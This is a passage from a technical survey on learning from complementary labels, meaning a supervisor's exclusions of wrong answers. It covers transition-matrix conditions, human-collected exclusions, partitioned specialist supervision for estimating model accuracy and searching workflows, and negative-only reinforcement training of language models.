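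The distance between uniform rows is 2/(K − 1) for K options, so it shrinks as options are added and is about 0.02 for 100 options. Closer rows also make the student more sensitive to mistakes in the matrix. If the rows it uses are wrong by at most e, Lin and Lin's bound on the error rate rises by 2e divided by the smallest distance between rows. An e of 0.01 adds 2 percentage points to the bound with the singular matrix and 99 points with 100 uniform options.

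Yu and colleagues tested a singular matrix on MNIST's handwritten digits, with at most three possible exclusions for each digit. The model reached 98.65% accuracy, compared with 98.63% using an invertible matrix of the same kind and 99.12% using ordinary labels. They concluded that invertibility is sometimes unnecessary in practice. The result on distinct rows explains this finding, because nearly every digit has one definite answer.

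### When every wrong option has some chance of exclusion

Earlier research on partial labels reached a related condition. In this setting, each item comes with a set of candidates that includes the right answer, like the set left after a supervisor rejects some wrong answers. *Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) used this approach to name faces in the television series *Lost*. The screenplay shows which characters appear in a scene but not whose face is whose, so it rules out only the absent characters. Across 16 episodes, the method mislabelled 6% of faces when choosing among 8 characters and 13% when choosing among 32. If two characters had appeared only together, the screenplay could not have shown which face belonged to which character.

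Cour and colleagues call the crucial quantity the ambiguity degree, ε. It is the highest probability, over all items and all wrong options, that a wrong option stays among the candidates. The lowest chance that the supervisor excludes a given wrong option is therefore 1 − ε. They prove that

error rate ≤ (rate at which the student picks an excluded option) / (1 − ε)

Under uniform exclusion with four options, a wrong option survives with probability 2/3, so the true error rate is at most three times the observed one. Chou and colleagues use the same factor, K − 1, to measure accuracy without right answers. If ε is 1, the bound gives no information, because a student could always choose a wrong option that the supervisor never excludes.

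Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, show that when the ambiguity degree is below 1, it is enough to choose any classifier that never picks an excluded option. Apart from logarithmic terms, their bound requires about 12 times as many labels as ordinary learning for ten uniform options, and about 137 times as many for 100. These multiples are much smaller than the 81 and 9,801 in Ishida and colleagues' analysis because Liu and Dietterich assume one definite answer per item and no mistaken exclusions, so a single contradiction rules out a classifier.

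They also prove that this method fails if some wrong classifier never picks an excluded option. Ruling out such classifiers is slightly different from requiring an ambiguity degree below 1. Even if the supervisor never excludes B when A is right, the student can still succeed as long as it cannot represent a classifier that mistakes A for B.

Liu and Dietterich's method does not use the transition matrix, and a student that knows the matrix can recover the right answer under weaker conditions. Suppose a supervisor always excludes B when A is right, C when B is right, and A when C is right. When A is right, the labels never exclude C, so the ambiguity degree is 1, and a student that only crosses out options is left with two on every item. But the rows of the matrix are distinct, so a student that knows them can infer from "not B" that A is right.

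A student with the matrix can learn to tell A from B even when the supervisor never rejects B when A is right, as long as the supervisor behaves differently when B is right. If the supervisor behaves the same way in both cases, the student can't use the labels to tell A from B. Wang, Ning and Roth also prove that a second supervisor with independent habits helps only if that supervisor treats A and B differently.

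### Asking the same question again

These guarantees do not yet show that a student can surpass its supervisor. One way to check is to ask the supervisor about the same item many times. Suppose the right answer is A, and the supervisor chooses each reply independently at random, using the probabilities in A's row of the singular matrix. After 13 questions, there is a 95% chance that it has excluded each of B, C and D at least once. Anyone who tallied the replies could then identify A, even though the supervisor never named it.

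Because a supervisor sees the item but not its right answer, its choices can follow A's row on A's items only if it can already tell those items from the others, whether or not it could say how. With repeated questions, such a supervisor's elimination score is 100%. A student trained on one exclusion for each of thousands of items may become just as accurate, but it has only extracted information the supervisor already had.

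The outcome is different if the supervisor always rules out the same answer for a given item. Suppose a physician can read blood tests but not scans. Each patient gets one of four tests at random, and each test confirms or rules out one of four diagnoses. The developers keep only the negative results. However often they ask about a patient, the physician rules out the same disease and has to guess among the other three. A student that sees the scans and the exclusions can learn that patients with a certain shadow on the lung never receive the label "not a lung tumour". It can then diagnose new patients from their scans alone, which the physician could not do in any number of attempts. The student gains this ability by combining true statements about different patients.

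The student gains only if the reasons for the physician's exclusion vary in ways that are hidden from the student and unrelated to the features it learns from. If each patient's file also showed the test result, a flexible student could use the result to predict the physician's exclusion and learn nothing about the scan.

Real supervisors mix both cases. A language model that samples its replies may exclude different options on different attempts, while a person who remembers the item will probably repeat their earlier answer. Developers can check how much a supervisor's exclusions vary by asking again about a sample of items. If tallies of these exclusions identify the right answers, the student should have to beat the tallies rather than a single exclusion.

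### Exclusions only on easy items

The assumption that exclusions depend only on the right answer fails badly when the supervisor can rule out answers only on easy items, because the labels then contain no information about the hard ones. Cour and colleagues extend their bound to this case by adding the share of items on which the assumption fails. If 30% of items are hard, a student that never picks an excluded option could still be wrong 30% of the time. More exclusions would not reveal these errors, because the supervisor cannot rule out any answers on the hard items.

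The problem is harder to notice if the supervisor labels every item but rules out only the obvious errors on hard ones. Suppose half of the items are easy and receive uniform exclusions. On the other half, the supervisor cannot distinguish A from B or C from D, so it excludes only options from the wrong pair. Averaged over all items, the matrix is:

| Right answer | Excludes A | Excludes B | Excludes C | Excludes D |
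|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.17 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0 |

This matrix is invertible, so it appears to meet the condition of Yu and colleagues' theorem. But on a hard item, the labels exclude C and D equally often whether A or B is right. A student that learns the easy items perfectly and guesses between two options on the hard ones scores 75%. The condition that Wang, Ning and Roth prove sufficient rules out this case because it must hold for every input, not just on average.

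The student may still do better than 75% if the features that separate A from B on easy items also work on hard ones. But the exclusions on the hard items cannot show whether this has happened.

### Estimating the matrix

A student that needs to know the matrix usually cannot work it out from exclusions alone. The supervisor above excludes B when the answer is A, C when it is B, and A when it is C. Another supervisor might do the reverse, excluding C when the answer is A, A when it is B, and B when it is C. The label "not B" means the answer is A if it comes from the first supervisor and C if it comes from the second. Any set of labels fits both supervisors perfectly, but they imply different answers for every item. One correctly labelled item would show which supervisor the student has.

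Yu and colleagues estimate the matrix with 5 or 10 correctly labelled items per class, chosen because their answers are obvious:

1. They train a network to predict which option the label will exclude for each item.
2. They apply it to the items known to belong to class A. Since A is certainly right for these, the predicted exclusion probabilities are estimates of A's row.
3. They average the predictions over those items and repeat the process for every other class.

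On CIFAR-10's ten classes of photographs, the quality of the estimate depended on how widely the exclusions were spread:

| Exclusions for each class | Accuracy, true matrix | Accuracy, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|
| All nine wrong classes, equally often | 73.4% | 43.0% |
| All nine, some more often than others | 78.8% | 70.6% |
| Only three of the nine | 85.3% | 84.6% |

Ordinary labels gave 90.8%. Concentrating the exclusions on a few options helped because the student learned more from each label and the matrix was easier to estimate. Developers who know that the exclusions are uniform can avoid the poor result in the first row, because they can write the matrix down without estimating it.

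Yu and colleagues say the matrix cannot be estimated without outside information, but that information does not always have to be right answers. If each item has one definite answer, the supervisor makes no mistakes, and every wrong option has some chance of being excluded, then the right answer is the only option the labels never exclude. The student can find it first and estimate the matrix afterwards. When a supervisor never excludes some wrong options, or sometimes rejects the right answer, the usual solution is to add a few correct labels.

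### Exclusions made by people

Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, collected exclusions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk instead of generating them by computer. Each worker saw an image and four randomly drawn classes, and chose one class that was wrong. Three workers labelled each image, and the pay was three cents for ten images. The four resulting data sets have 10 or 20 classes. Wang and colleagues dropped a planned 100-class version because existing methods could not learn from that many classes, even with error-free, uniform exclusions.

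The workers mistakenly marked the right class as wrong in 2.8% to 5.2% of labels. These rates are low partly because even random picking would make this mistake only 10% of the time with ten classes and 5% with twenty. On the two sets based on CIFAR images, the workers made 61% and 44% fewer mistakes than random picking would. In comparable collections of ordinary labels, people made 80% and 73% fewer.

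The exclusions were also far from uniform. In the ten-class CIFAR set, workers preferred to exclude "airplane" and "automobile", but tended to exclude animals when the image showed a vehicle. In a set based on ImageNet photographs, they preferred to exclude easily recognized classes such as "pizza" and "torch" over "cardigan" and "alp".

Students learned much less from these labels than from synthetic ones. The table shows Yu and colleagues' method with one exclusion per image. In the last column, it used a matrix that Wang and colleagues measured by comparing the exclusions with the true labels:

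| Data set | Synthetic uniform exclusions | Human exclusions, matrix assumed uniform | Human exclusions, measured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 64.2% | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 21.5% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 36.3% | 23.9% | 30.2% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 12.6% | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause on the CIFAR sets. They first replaced each human label with a random draw from the measured matrix, so that labels no longer depended on the individual image. Accuracy changed little, and most of the changes were slight drops, so the assumption that exclusions depend only on the class did no visible harm. Next they removed the mistaken labels in stages, and accuracy rose towards the level of the synthetic data. The remaining bias had little effect on the students' best accuracy, though it made them overfit more in later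 training. The mistaken labels were therefore the main problem, even at a rate of 4%.

A later comparison by Mai and colleagues supports this. When a vision-language model replaced the human workers on ten-class CIFAR, the rate of mistakenly rejecting the right class fell from 3.9% to 0.24%, and the student's accuracy rose from 39% to 57%. A supervisor who never makes this mistake and picks evenly among the nine wrong classes names each of them about 11% of the time. The student learns from the gap between that rate and the rate for the right class, so rejecting the right class 4% of the time removes over a third of the gap.

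These data sets are weaker evidence about supervisors who do not know the answer. Almost anyone can recognize a cat or an airplane, so the workers could have supplied ordinary labels. The finding that exclusions hardly depend on the image may not hold in medicine, where a supervisor might be able to exclude a rival diagnosis in one patient but not in another.

The published accuracies may also be optimistic, because researchers usually use true labels to choose training settings. When Wang and colleagues chose the learning rate using only exclusions, accuracy fell by up to about 5 points.

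### Biased exclusion with many classes

With 100 classes, a model learns little from exclusions chosen uniformly at random, but it can learn from strongly biased ones. Yu and colleagues drew the exclusions for each class from only five wrong classes, chosen at random. With one exclusion per image and an estimated matrix of exclusion probabilities, accuracy was 60.3% on 100 classes and 49.7% on 200, compared with 69.6% and 63.3% with ordinary labels.

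The improvement comes from the extra information the labels carry about the right answer. If each class has only five possible exclusions, then a label such as "not a tractor" is possible for only about five classes. A student that knows the matrix of possible exclusions can therefore narrow 100 classes to about five, a gain of roughly 4 bits, compared with 0.014 bits from a uniform exclusion among 100 options. The labels could carry this information because a computer generated them from the true classes. A human supervisor who excluded answers in the same pattern would already have to be able to tell the classes apart, and repeated questions would reveal the right answers.

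Mai and colleagues tried to create a useful bias deliberately. In their first version, they assigned four wrong options to each class and had a vision-language model choose one for each image in that class. On 20 classes, students reached about 70% accuracy, more than three times what they reached under uniform exclusion. But picking one of the four at random produced equally good labels. The information came from how the options were assigned to classes, which required the true labels, and not from the model's judgement.

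The second version uses no true labels at this stage. A network trained on unlabelled images groups the training images by similarity into as many clusters as there are classes. Each cluster receives four random options, and the vision-language model chooses one that does not fit the image. With 100 classes, the right answer is rarely among the four options, and only 0.026% of the exclusions were wrong. The method then estimates the matrix from five true labels per class.

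Mai and colleagues compared the result with two alternatives. One trained a student on the vision-language model's direct answers. The other added the five true labels per class to the training data, alongside perfect uniform exclusions:

| Classes | Uniform exclusions | Biased exclusions | Model's direct answers | Uniform exclusions plus five true labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 85.1% | 77.9% |
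| 20 | 20.5% | 50.8% | 33.2% | 46.0% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 46.7% | 36.5% | 44.5% |
| 200 | 4.0% | 32.2% | 16.5% | 27.2% |

These results also show that a student can learn without an invertible matrix. In the sets with many classes, no label ever excluded certain classes, so the matrix had columns of zeros and was singular. The student could still learn from differences between the rows, but it did have to use the matrix. Two methods designed for roughly uniform exclusions fell to about 5% accuracy on 20 classes and 1% on 100, no better than guessing.

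With 20 or more classes, students learned more from the vision-language model's exclusions than from its direct answers, as expected if a supervisor rejects wrong answers more reliably than it produces right ones. But the exclusions also contained information about which cluster an image probably belonged to, and the estimated matrix added information from the true labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the supervisor's judgements. The last column suggests that a few true labels can explain much of the improvement over uniform exclusions. Biased exclusions still had an advantage of 2 to 5 points, much of which may have come from the clusters.

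## Pooling specialists who each know one field

Biased exclusions are hard to use when nobody knows the bias. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly choosing which option a supervisor judges. Their method, partitioned human supervision, is for questions that span several fields, where no expert can name the answer but each can tell whether it lies in their field. They use these labels to measure a model's accuracy without an answer key, and then to choose between ways of using a model.

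### The protocol

Each option corresponds to one field, and each field has one specialist. For every question, the developers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. They record a "yes" as an ordinary label and a "no" as a complementary label that excludes the field. As with the panel of four specialists described earlier, the random choice makes the exclusions uniform, even if some diagnoses are rare, because it does not depend on the case.

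Every question also has a 1/K chance of a "yes", whatever its answer. A thousand four-option questions therefore produce about 250 ordinary labels and 750 complementary ones, and both groups are random samples of the questions.

### Accuracy without an answer key

Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of questions with complementary labels on which the model avoids the excluded option. When the general risk estimator of Ishida and colleagues only counts mistakes, it puts the error rate at K − 1 times the share of questions on which the model picks the excluded option, which is 1 − q. The accuracy is therefore

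A = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q) = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions and avoids the excluded option on 276. Then q is 0.92, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.92 − 2, or 76%. The raw 92% is misleading because random guessing would avoid the excluded option 75% of the time.

The estimate is noisier than one from ordinary labels. Its variance with n labels is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points, against 2.5 for 300 ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues also prove a bound that assumes nothing about the variance. It puts the estimate within 24 points of the truth with 95% confidence, while the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 9 points.

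Dividing one variance by the other shows that 1 + (K − 2)/A exclusions are as informative as one ordinary label. Matching 300 ordinary labels in the example takes about 1,090 exclusions. The exchange rate gets worse with more options and with weaker models:

| Options | Model's accuracy | Exclusions that match one ordinary label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 78% | 11.3 |
| 16 | 90% | 16.6 |
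| 16 | 20% | 71 |

The last row is so high because weak models are hard to tell apart by how often they pick the excluded option. With 16 options, a model that is right 20% of the time picks it on 5.3% of questions, compared with 6.0% for a model that is right 10% of the time.

All of this depends on random assignment, but hospitals send each patient to the specialist whose field looks most likely. Exclusions would therefore concentrate on plausible diagnoses, which are also the ones a model is most likely to choose by mistake. If the labels excluded the 76%-accurate model's answer every time it was wrong, q would be 0.76 and the estimated accuracy 28%. The estimate would be 100% if they excluded only absurd options that the model never picks. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against asking raters for the most plausible wrong option.

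### Adding the ordinary labels

The protocol produces some ordinary labels too, and these give a second estimate of the same accuracy. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates by inverse-variance weighting, which gives the less noisy one more weight:

weight on the ordinary estimate = (variance of the complementary estimate) / (sum of the two variances)

Suppose that 400 four-option questions produce 100 ordinary labels and 300 exclusions. The model gets 80 of the 100 right, and the exclusions give an accuracy estimate of 76%. The two estimates have standard deviations of 4.0 and 4.7 points, so the ordinary one gets a weight of 0.58. The combined estimate is 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. About 183 ordinary labels would give the same precision, so each question to a specialist was worth a little under half an ordinary label.

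The other method, maximum likelihood, finds the accuracy that makes both observed counts most probable. The solution is the root of a quadratic equation. It is nearly equal to the weighted average in large samples but can differ in small ones. If there are only a few ordinary-labelled questions and a model happens to get them all right, the estimated variance of that score is zero, so inverse-variance weighting ignores the exclusions completely, while maximum likelihood still uses them.

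### Tests with generated labels

Yin and colleagues tested the estimators on four multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, MedQA uses questions from US medical licensing exams, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH-MC contains competition mathematics problems in multiple-choice form. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered the first three, and the older GPT-4.1-nano answered MATH-MC.

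The table compares the estimates with the accuracy measured on the whole answer key. The samples contained 300 ordinary labels and 300 exclusions, or 120 of each for GPQA. The last column combines the ordinary labels with K − 1 times as many exclusions. Figures after ± are estimated standard deviations, and all results are averages of three runs.

| Benchmark | Options | Whole answer key | Ordinary labels | Same number of exclusions | Ordinary labels and exclusions, weighted |
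|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH-MC, direct answers | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH-MC, step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

Adding exclusions reduced the average error across the five tests from 1.9 points to 1.4. On MMLU-Pro, 2,700 exclusions added about as much precision as 240 more ordinary labels would have. The GPQA estimate was 5.6 points too high, and Yin and colleagues point out that this benchmark is so small that even the full answer key leaves considerable uncertainty.

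A computer generated all of these exclusions by using the answer keys to pick a wrong option at random. The labels therefore met the uniform assumption exactly, so the tests mainly confirm the algebra and show the size of the sampling error. The options on these benchmarks also don't correspond to different fields. All four answers to a chemistry question are about chemistry, and a chemist who can reliably reject any one of them can probably answer the question.

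Two other data sets are closer to the intended use. *EDINET-Bench*, built from ten years of Japanese companies' annual reports, includes a task of identifying a company's industry from 16 options. Medical Abstracts contains summaries of medical papers in five disease categories. Yin and colleagues chose it because they knew of no public medical benchmark whose categories match medical specialties. Here too, they simulated the specialists from the true labels.

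| Data set | Ordinary labels | Exclusions | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDINET-Bench, 496 reports | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| EDINET-Bench, extended to 3,269 reports | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |
| Medical Abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |

On the original EDINET-Bench data, the exclusions alone give a 95% interval from −22% to 43%, which is too wide to be useful for judging a model. The published error bars are consistent with 31 "yes" and 465 "no" answers, the split expected with 16 fields. At an accuracy near 20%, those 465 exclusions add only as much precision as 7 ordinary labels. Medical Abstracts has fewer categories, thousands of items and a more accurate model, and all three estimates are precise.

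### Which specialist to ask

To measure one model's accuracy, developers can look at its answer first and ask the panel's specialist in that field, instead of choosing a specialist at random. If the answer is "lung tumour", the lung specialist's yes or no shows whether it is right, so one question gives as much information about the model's accuracy as an ordinary label.

They can also keep asking different specialists about the same item until one says yes, or until only one field is left. This produces an ordinary label, and takes an average of 2.25 questions with four fields and 8.4 with sixteen. The table compares the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy for a fixed number of questions to specialists, assuming that the specialists make no mistakes:

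| Who gets the question | 4 fields, 76% accuracy, 400 questions | 16 fields, 20% accuracy, 496 questions |
|---|---|---|
| One random specialist per item | 3.2 points | 6.5 points |
| One specialist after another until the field is known | 3.2 points | 5.2 points |
| The specialist in the field the model named | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |

By this calculation, the random protocol is never clearly the best choice for measuring a single model, and with many fields it is by far the worst. But it has practical advantages. Specialists don't see the model's answer, so it cannot influence them, and no item has to wait for several people. The labels can also be reused, whereas a "no" to one model's answer is little help in evaluating a second model that answered differently. Reuse matters most when developers want to compare many versions of a system.

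### Choosing between workflows

Yin and colleagues make such a comparison in their last experiment, where they use exclusions to improve a system as well as measure it. The system is a workflow, a program that calls a language model several times, for example to draft, criticize and revise an answer. Two existing methods, ADAS and AFlow, search for good workflows automatically. A language model proposes a workflow, the method scores it on validation questions, and the scores guide later proposals. These methods normally need right answers to calculate the scores, but Yin and colleagues use exclusions instead.

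The searches used 88 validation questions for GPQA and 120 each for MATH-MC and Medical Abstracts. Yin and colleagues tried two scores, the raw share of questions on which a workflow avoided the excluded option and the accuracy estimated from that share. They then measured the selected workflows on 458 test questions for GPQA and 800 for each of the others:

| Benchmark | ADAS, raw share | ADAS, estimated accuracy | AFlow, raw share | AFlow, estimated accuracy |
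|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| MATH-MC | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical Abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

The main comparison includes only the better of the two results for each method and benchmark. On that basis, ADAS and AFlow consistently beat seven hand-designed workflows, such as having several copies of a model debate the answer.

Reporting the better variant favours the searches, by as much as 6 points for ADAS on Medical Abstracts. The two scores should also lead to the same choice, because estimated accuracy is a linear rescaling of the raw share and so ranks any set of workflows in the same order on the same validation questions. The rescaling multiplies noise and real differences between workflows by the same factor, so it does not make a better workflow harder to pick out, although Yin and colleagues suggest that the amplified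 noise hurts on hard benchmarks. The scale can still matter if the search uses the size of the scores to decide what to try next. Otherwise, the gaps between the two variants reflect chance differences between searches, and a lead of a few points over a hand-made workflow could also be due to chance.

The validation scores were noisy. With one exclusion per question, a workflow's estimated accuracy has a standard deviation of about 12 points on GPQA and 10 on Medical Abstracts. Comparing workflows on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a search can still easily select a workflow that scored well by chance over a better one. A control search with random scores would show how much of the improvement came from the exclusions and how much came simply from letting a language model design workflows.

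Yin and colleagues also describe the best workflows for Medical Abstracts. The ADAS workflow lists the medical principles in an abstract, then uses the list to classify it. The AFlow workflow writes a structured review, generates several answers and picks the most consistent. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that exclusions shaped how the systems reason. Both designs are sensible, but a language model might have proposed them whatever the scores were. Self-consistency, one of the hand-made designs, also already samples several answers and chooses the most common.

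The search changed only the instructions and the order of the calls, not the language model's weights. All the medical knowledge in the final system came from the model, and the exclusions could only help find a better way to use it. This is weaker evidence than the image experiments, in which networks learned their classes from exclusions.

### Better than each specialist, but not the panel

If K fields are equally common, a specialist who recognizes only their own field and guesses among the others answers 2/K of the questions correctly. This was 50% for the cardiologist with four diagnoses, and it falls to 40% with five fields and 12.5% with sixteen.

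The workflows for Medical Abstracts scored 68% to 69%, compared with 40% for such a specialist. However, the language model in the earlier accuracy tests scored about 70% on the same data set without using the specialists' judgements, so most of the lead over the specialists probably existed before the search began.

The panel scores 100% if its members make no mistakes, because asking every specialist reveals the answer. With five fields, this takes 2.8 questions per item on average. A system trained or selected this way can beat each specialist, but it cannot beat the panel on questions the panel can divide among its members. It could still be useful because it would answer new questions without anyone consulting the panel.

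### Questions that do not divide into fields

The protocol assumes that every answer belongs to exactly one field, which is often untrue in medicine. An overactive thyroid can cause an irregular heartbeat, and both the cardiologist and the thyroid specialist could rightly claim the case. If a model answers "thyroid disorder" for many such patients, no specialist excludes its answer, so its estimated accuracy based on exclusions is 100%. The estimate based on ordinary labels is 50%, because half of them name the heart. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a warning sign that the assumption has failed, and averaging them would hide it. *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision* (Wang et al., 2026) develops training methods for items with several correct labels, which would suit such cases better than a single-answer formula.

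Sometimes the correct answer lies outside every specialist's field. If a patient has a kidney disease and the panel has no kidney specialist, all four specialists correctly say no. Any answer the model picks from the list is wrong, but the label excludes that answer only a quarter of the time. The formula then gives an error rate of 75%, so the model appears to be right on 25% of these cases when it is wrong on all of them.

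Adding "none of these" as a fifth option makes the problem worse, because no specialist is responsible for rejecting it. A model that always chose it would never give an excluded answer, so the formula would put its accuracy at 4 × 1 − 3, or 100%. The Medical Abstracts data include a similar category, "general pathological conditions", which no single specialty covers. The simulated labels could exclude it only because they were generated from the correct answers.

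Developers can check for both problems by counting the "yes" answers. If there are four fields and every case belongs to exactly one, a quarter of the replies should be "yes". Overlapping fields raise that share and missing fields lower it, although the two effects can cancel out.

In a conference presentation, Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging as another possible use, where each engineering team reports that a fault is not on its side. However, many faults come from two components that each work as designed but make incompatible assumptions about each other. Every team could then truthfully rule itself out, and their combined reports would not identify the cause.

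Open-ended questions have no fixed list of options, so K is undefined. Developers could sort free-text answers by field and apply the formula to the fields, but this would measure only whether the model found the right field. A heart attack and a faulty valve, for example, would count as the same answer. If specialists can give more detailed judgements than yes or no, other methods may work better. Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AtC*, combine pooled human judgements with a model's assessments and report better accuracy than either alone. Yin and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit when people can no longer give feedback on a task and the line between right and wrong answers is unclear. Neither ordinary nor complementary labels are then well defined, and measuring accuracy would require a different approach.

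## Training language models by penalizing their wrong answers

If a language model writing its own answer has ten plausible tokens at each of 100 positions, it could write 10¹⁰⁰ different texts. A supervisor cannot reject that many one by one, so each rejection has to affect other texts too. Penalizing one answer also changes the probability of similar ones, because the model uses the same weights for every text. And because probabilities add up to one, any probability the rejected answer loses goes to other answers.

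In the image experiments, the student used a transition matrix, or the knowledge that exclusions were uniform, to infer what a rejection implied about the other options. Negative-only training provides no such information. It lowers the probability of answers judged wrong without directly raising the probability of any other answer, so the model's existing probabilities determine where the lost probability goes.

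### What one penalty does

At each position, the model gives every token v a score z(v), called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Suppose the supervisor rejects an answer in which the model wrote token y at this position. Training then tries to reduce p(y). Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the update, which has two parts:

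1. Raising y's own logit would increase p(y) at a rate of p(y) · (1 − p(y)). Training therefore lowers this logit by that amount, multiplied by the step size.
2. Raising the logit of another token v would reduce p(y) at a rate of p(y) · p(v), because it enlarges the sum in the denominator. Training therefore raises v's logit by that amount, again multiplied by the step size.

The table shows one update with a step size of 1. For simplicity, the model has only four options, each one token long, and the supervisor has rejected A:

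| Option | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.50 | −0.250 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.150 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 |

A loses about 9 percentage points, and B gains nearly three quarters of them. If the other options had shared the 9 points in proportion to their earlier probabilities, B would have gained only 60% of them. Negative-only training therefore favours the answer that was already the next most probable. The loss −log(1 − p), which Chou and colleagues used for complementary labels, moves the logits in exactly the same direction, but with a larger step.

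If B is right, one rejection has helped a lot. If B is also wrong and C is right, most of the probability A lost has gone to another wrong answer. The model will now give B more often, so the supervisor can reject B too. Penalizing B with the same step size leaves the four options at 0.47, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.05. A has regained most of what it lost, and two correct rejections have raised C only from 0.15 to 0.18. C gains each time because the supervisor doesn't penalize it, but the gain is proportional to C's probability. A right answer that starts at one in a million gains almost nothing, so the method depends on what the model already knows.

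Training programs usually divide the penalty by the token's probability at the time the model sampled it. The logit changes then become −(1 − p(y)) for the penalized token and +p(v) for every other token. Their direction stays the same, but rare tokens receive larger steps, which makes up for the model sampling them less often. If every option is wrong, these updates cancel out on average. Each option's logit falls when the model samples that option and rises by the same amount, on average, when it samples the others, so any lasting movement is due to chance.

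An answer contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the penalty applies to all of them, including those that had nothing to do with the mistake. The factor 1 − p(y) protects some of these tokens. If the model gives a token a probability of 99%, as it often does with routine grammar, the factor is 0.01 and the token's logit hardly changes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this lets the model unlearn mistakes without losing basic knowledge of language.

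### Experiments with an answer key

Zhu and colleagues tested negative-only training on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. The training set contained 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and each model generated eight solutions to each problem at a time. A verifier, here a program with the answer key, marked each solution right or wrong. One copy of each model learned only from its wrong solutions, and another learned only from its right ones.

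Two more copies learned from both kinds, using standard reinforcement-learning methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each reward with a second model's prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares it with the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem.

Zhu and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can find a right answer at all in 256 attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and two smaller sets of competition problems, in percent:

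| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

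Negative-only training raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points and came within a point of PPO and GRPO. It was the only method that never fell below the untrained model at pass@256. The differences on AIME 2025 are less informative because that set has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% means two more problems solved.

Negative-only training brought Qwen3-4B to a pass@1 of 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% for GRPO. Training only on right solutions did not improve the model and made it worse on MATH and AMC23. Zhu and colleagues had switched off Qwen3-4B's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. With that mode on, the untrained model scored 94.5%, so training mostly restored an ability the model already had.

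Positive-only training seems to do worse at high k because it reduces variety. It makes the right solutions the model happened to sample more likely and everything else less likely, including right solutions it did not sample. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, dropped quickly under positive-only training and stayed near its original level under negative-only training.

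These results show that a model can learn without positive examples, but they don't show that it can learn without a supervisor who knows the answers. When a verifier has the answer key, every solution it does not reject is right, so its rejections are enough to identify the right solutions. Negative-only training minimizes the total probability of wrong solutions, and positive-only training maximizes the total probability of right ones. These totals add up to one, so the two objectives are equivalent in theory. The results differ because training only approximates these objectives, with eight solutions per problem, several steps on each batch and a limit on the size of each change.

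Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results by keeping a little positive training. When they gave right solutions a reward of 0.1 and wrong ones −1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 76.6% at pass@1 on MATH and 96.7% at pass@256. Purely negative training made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, and this mixture avoided that decline.

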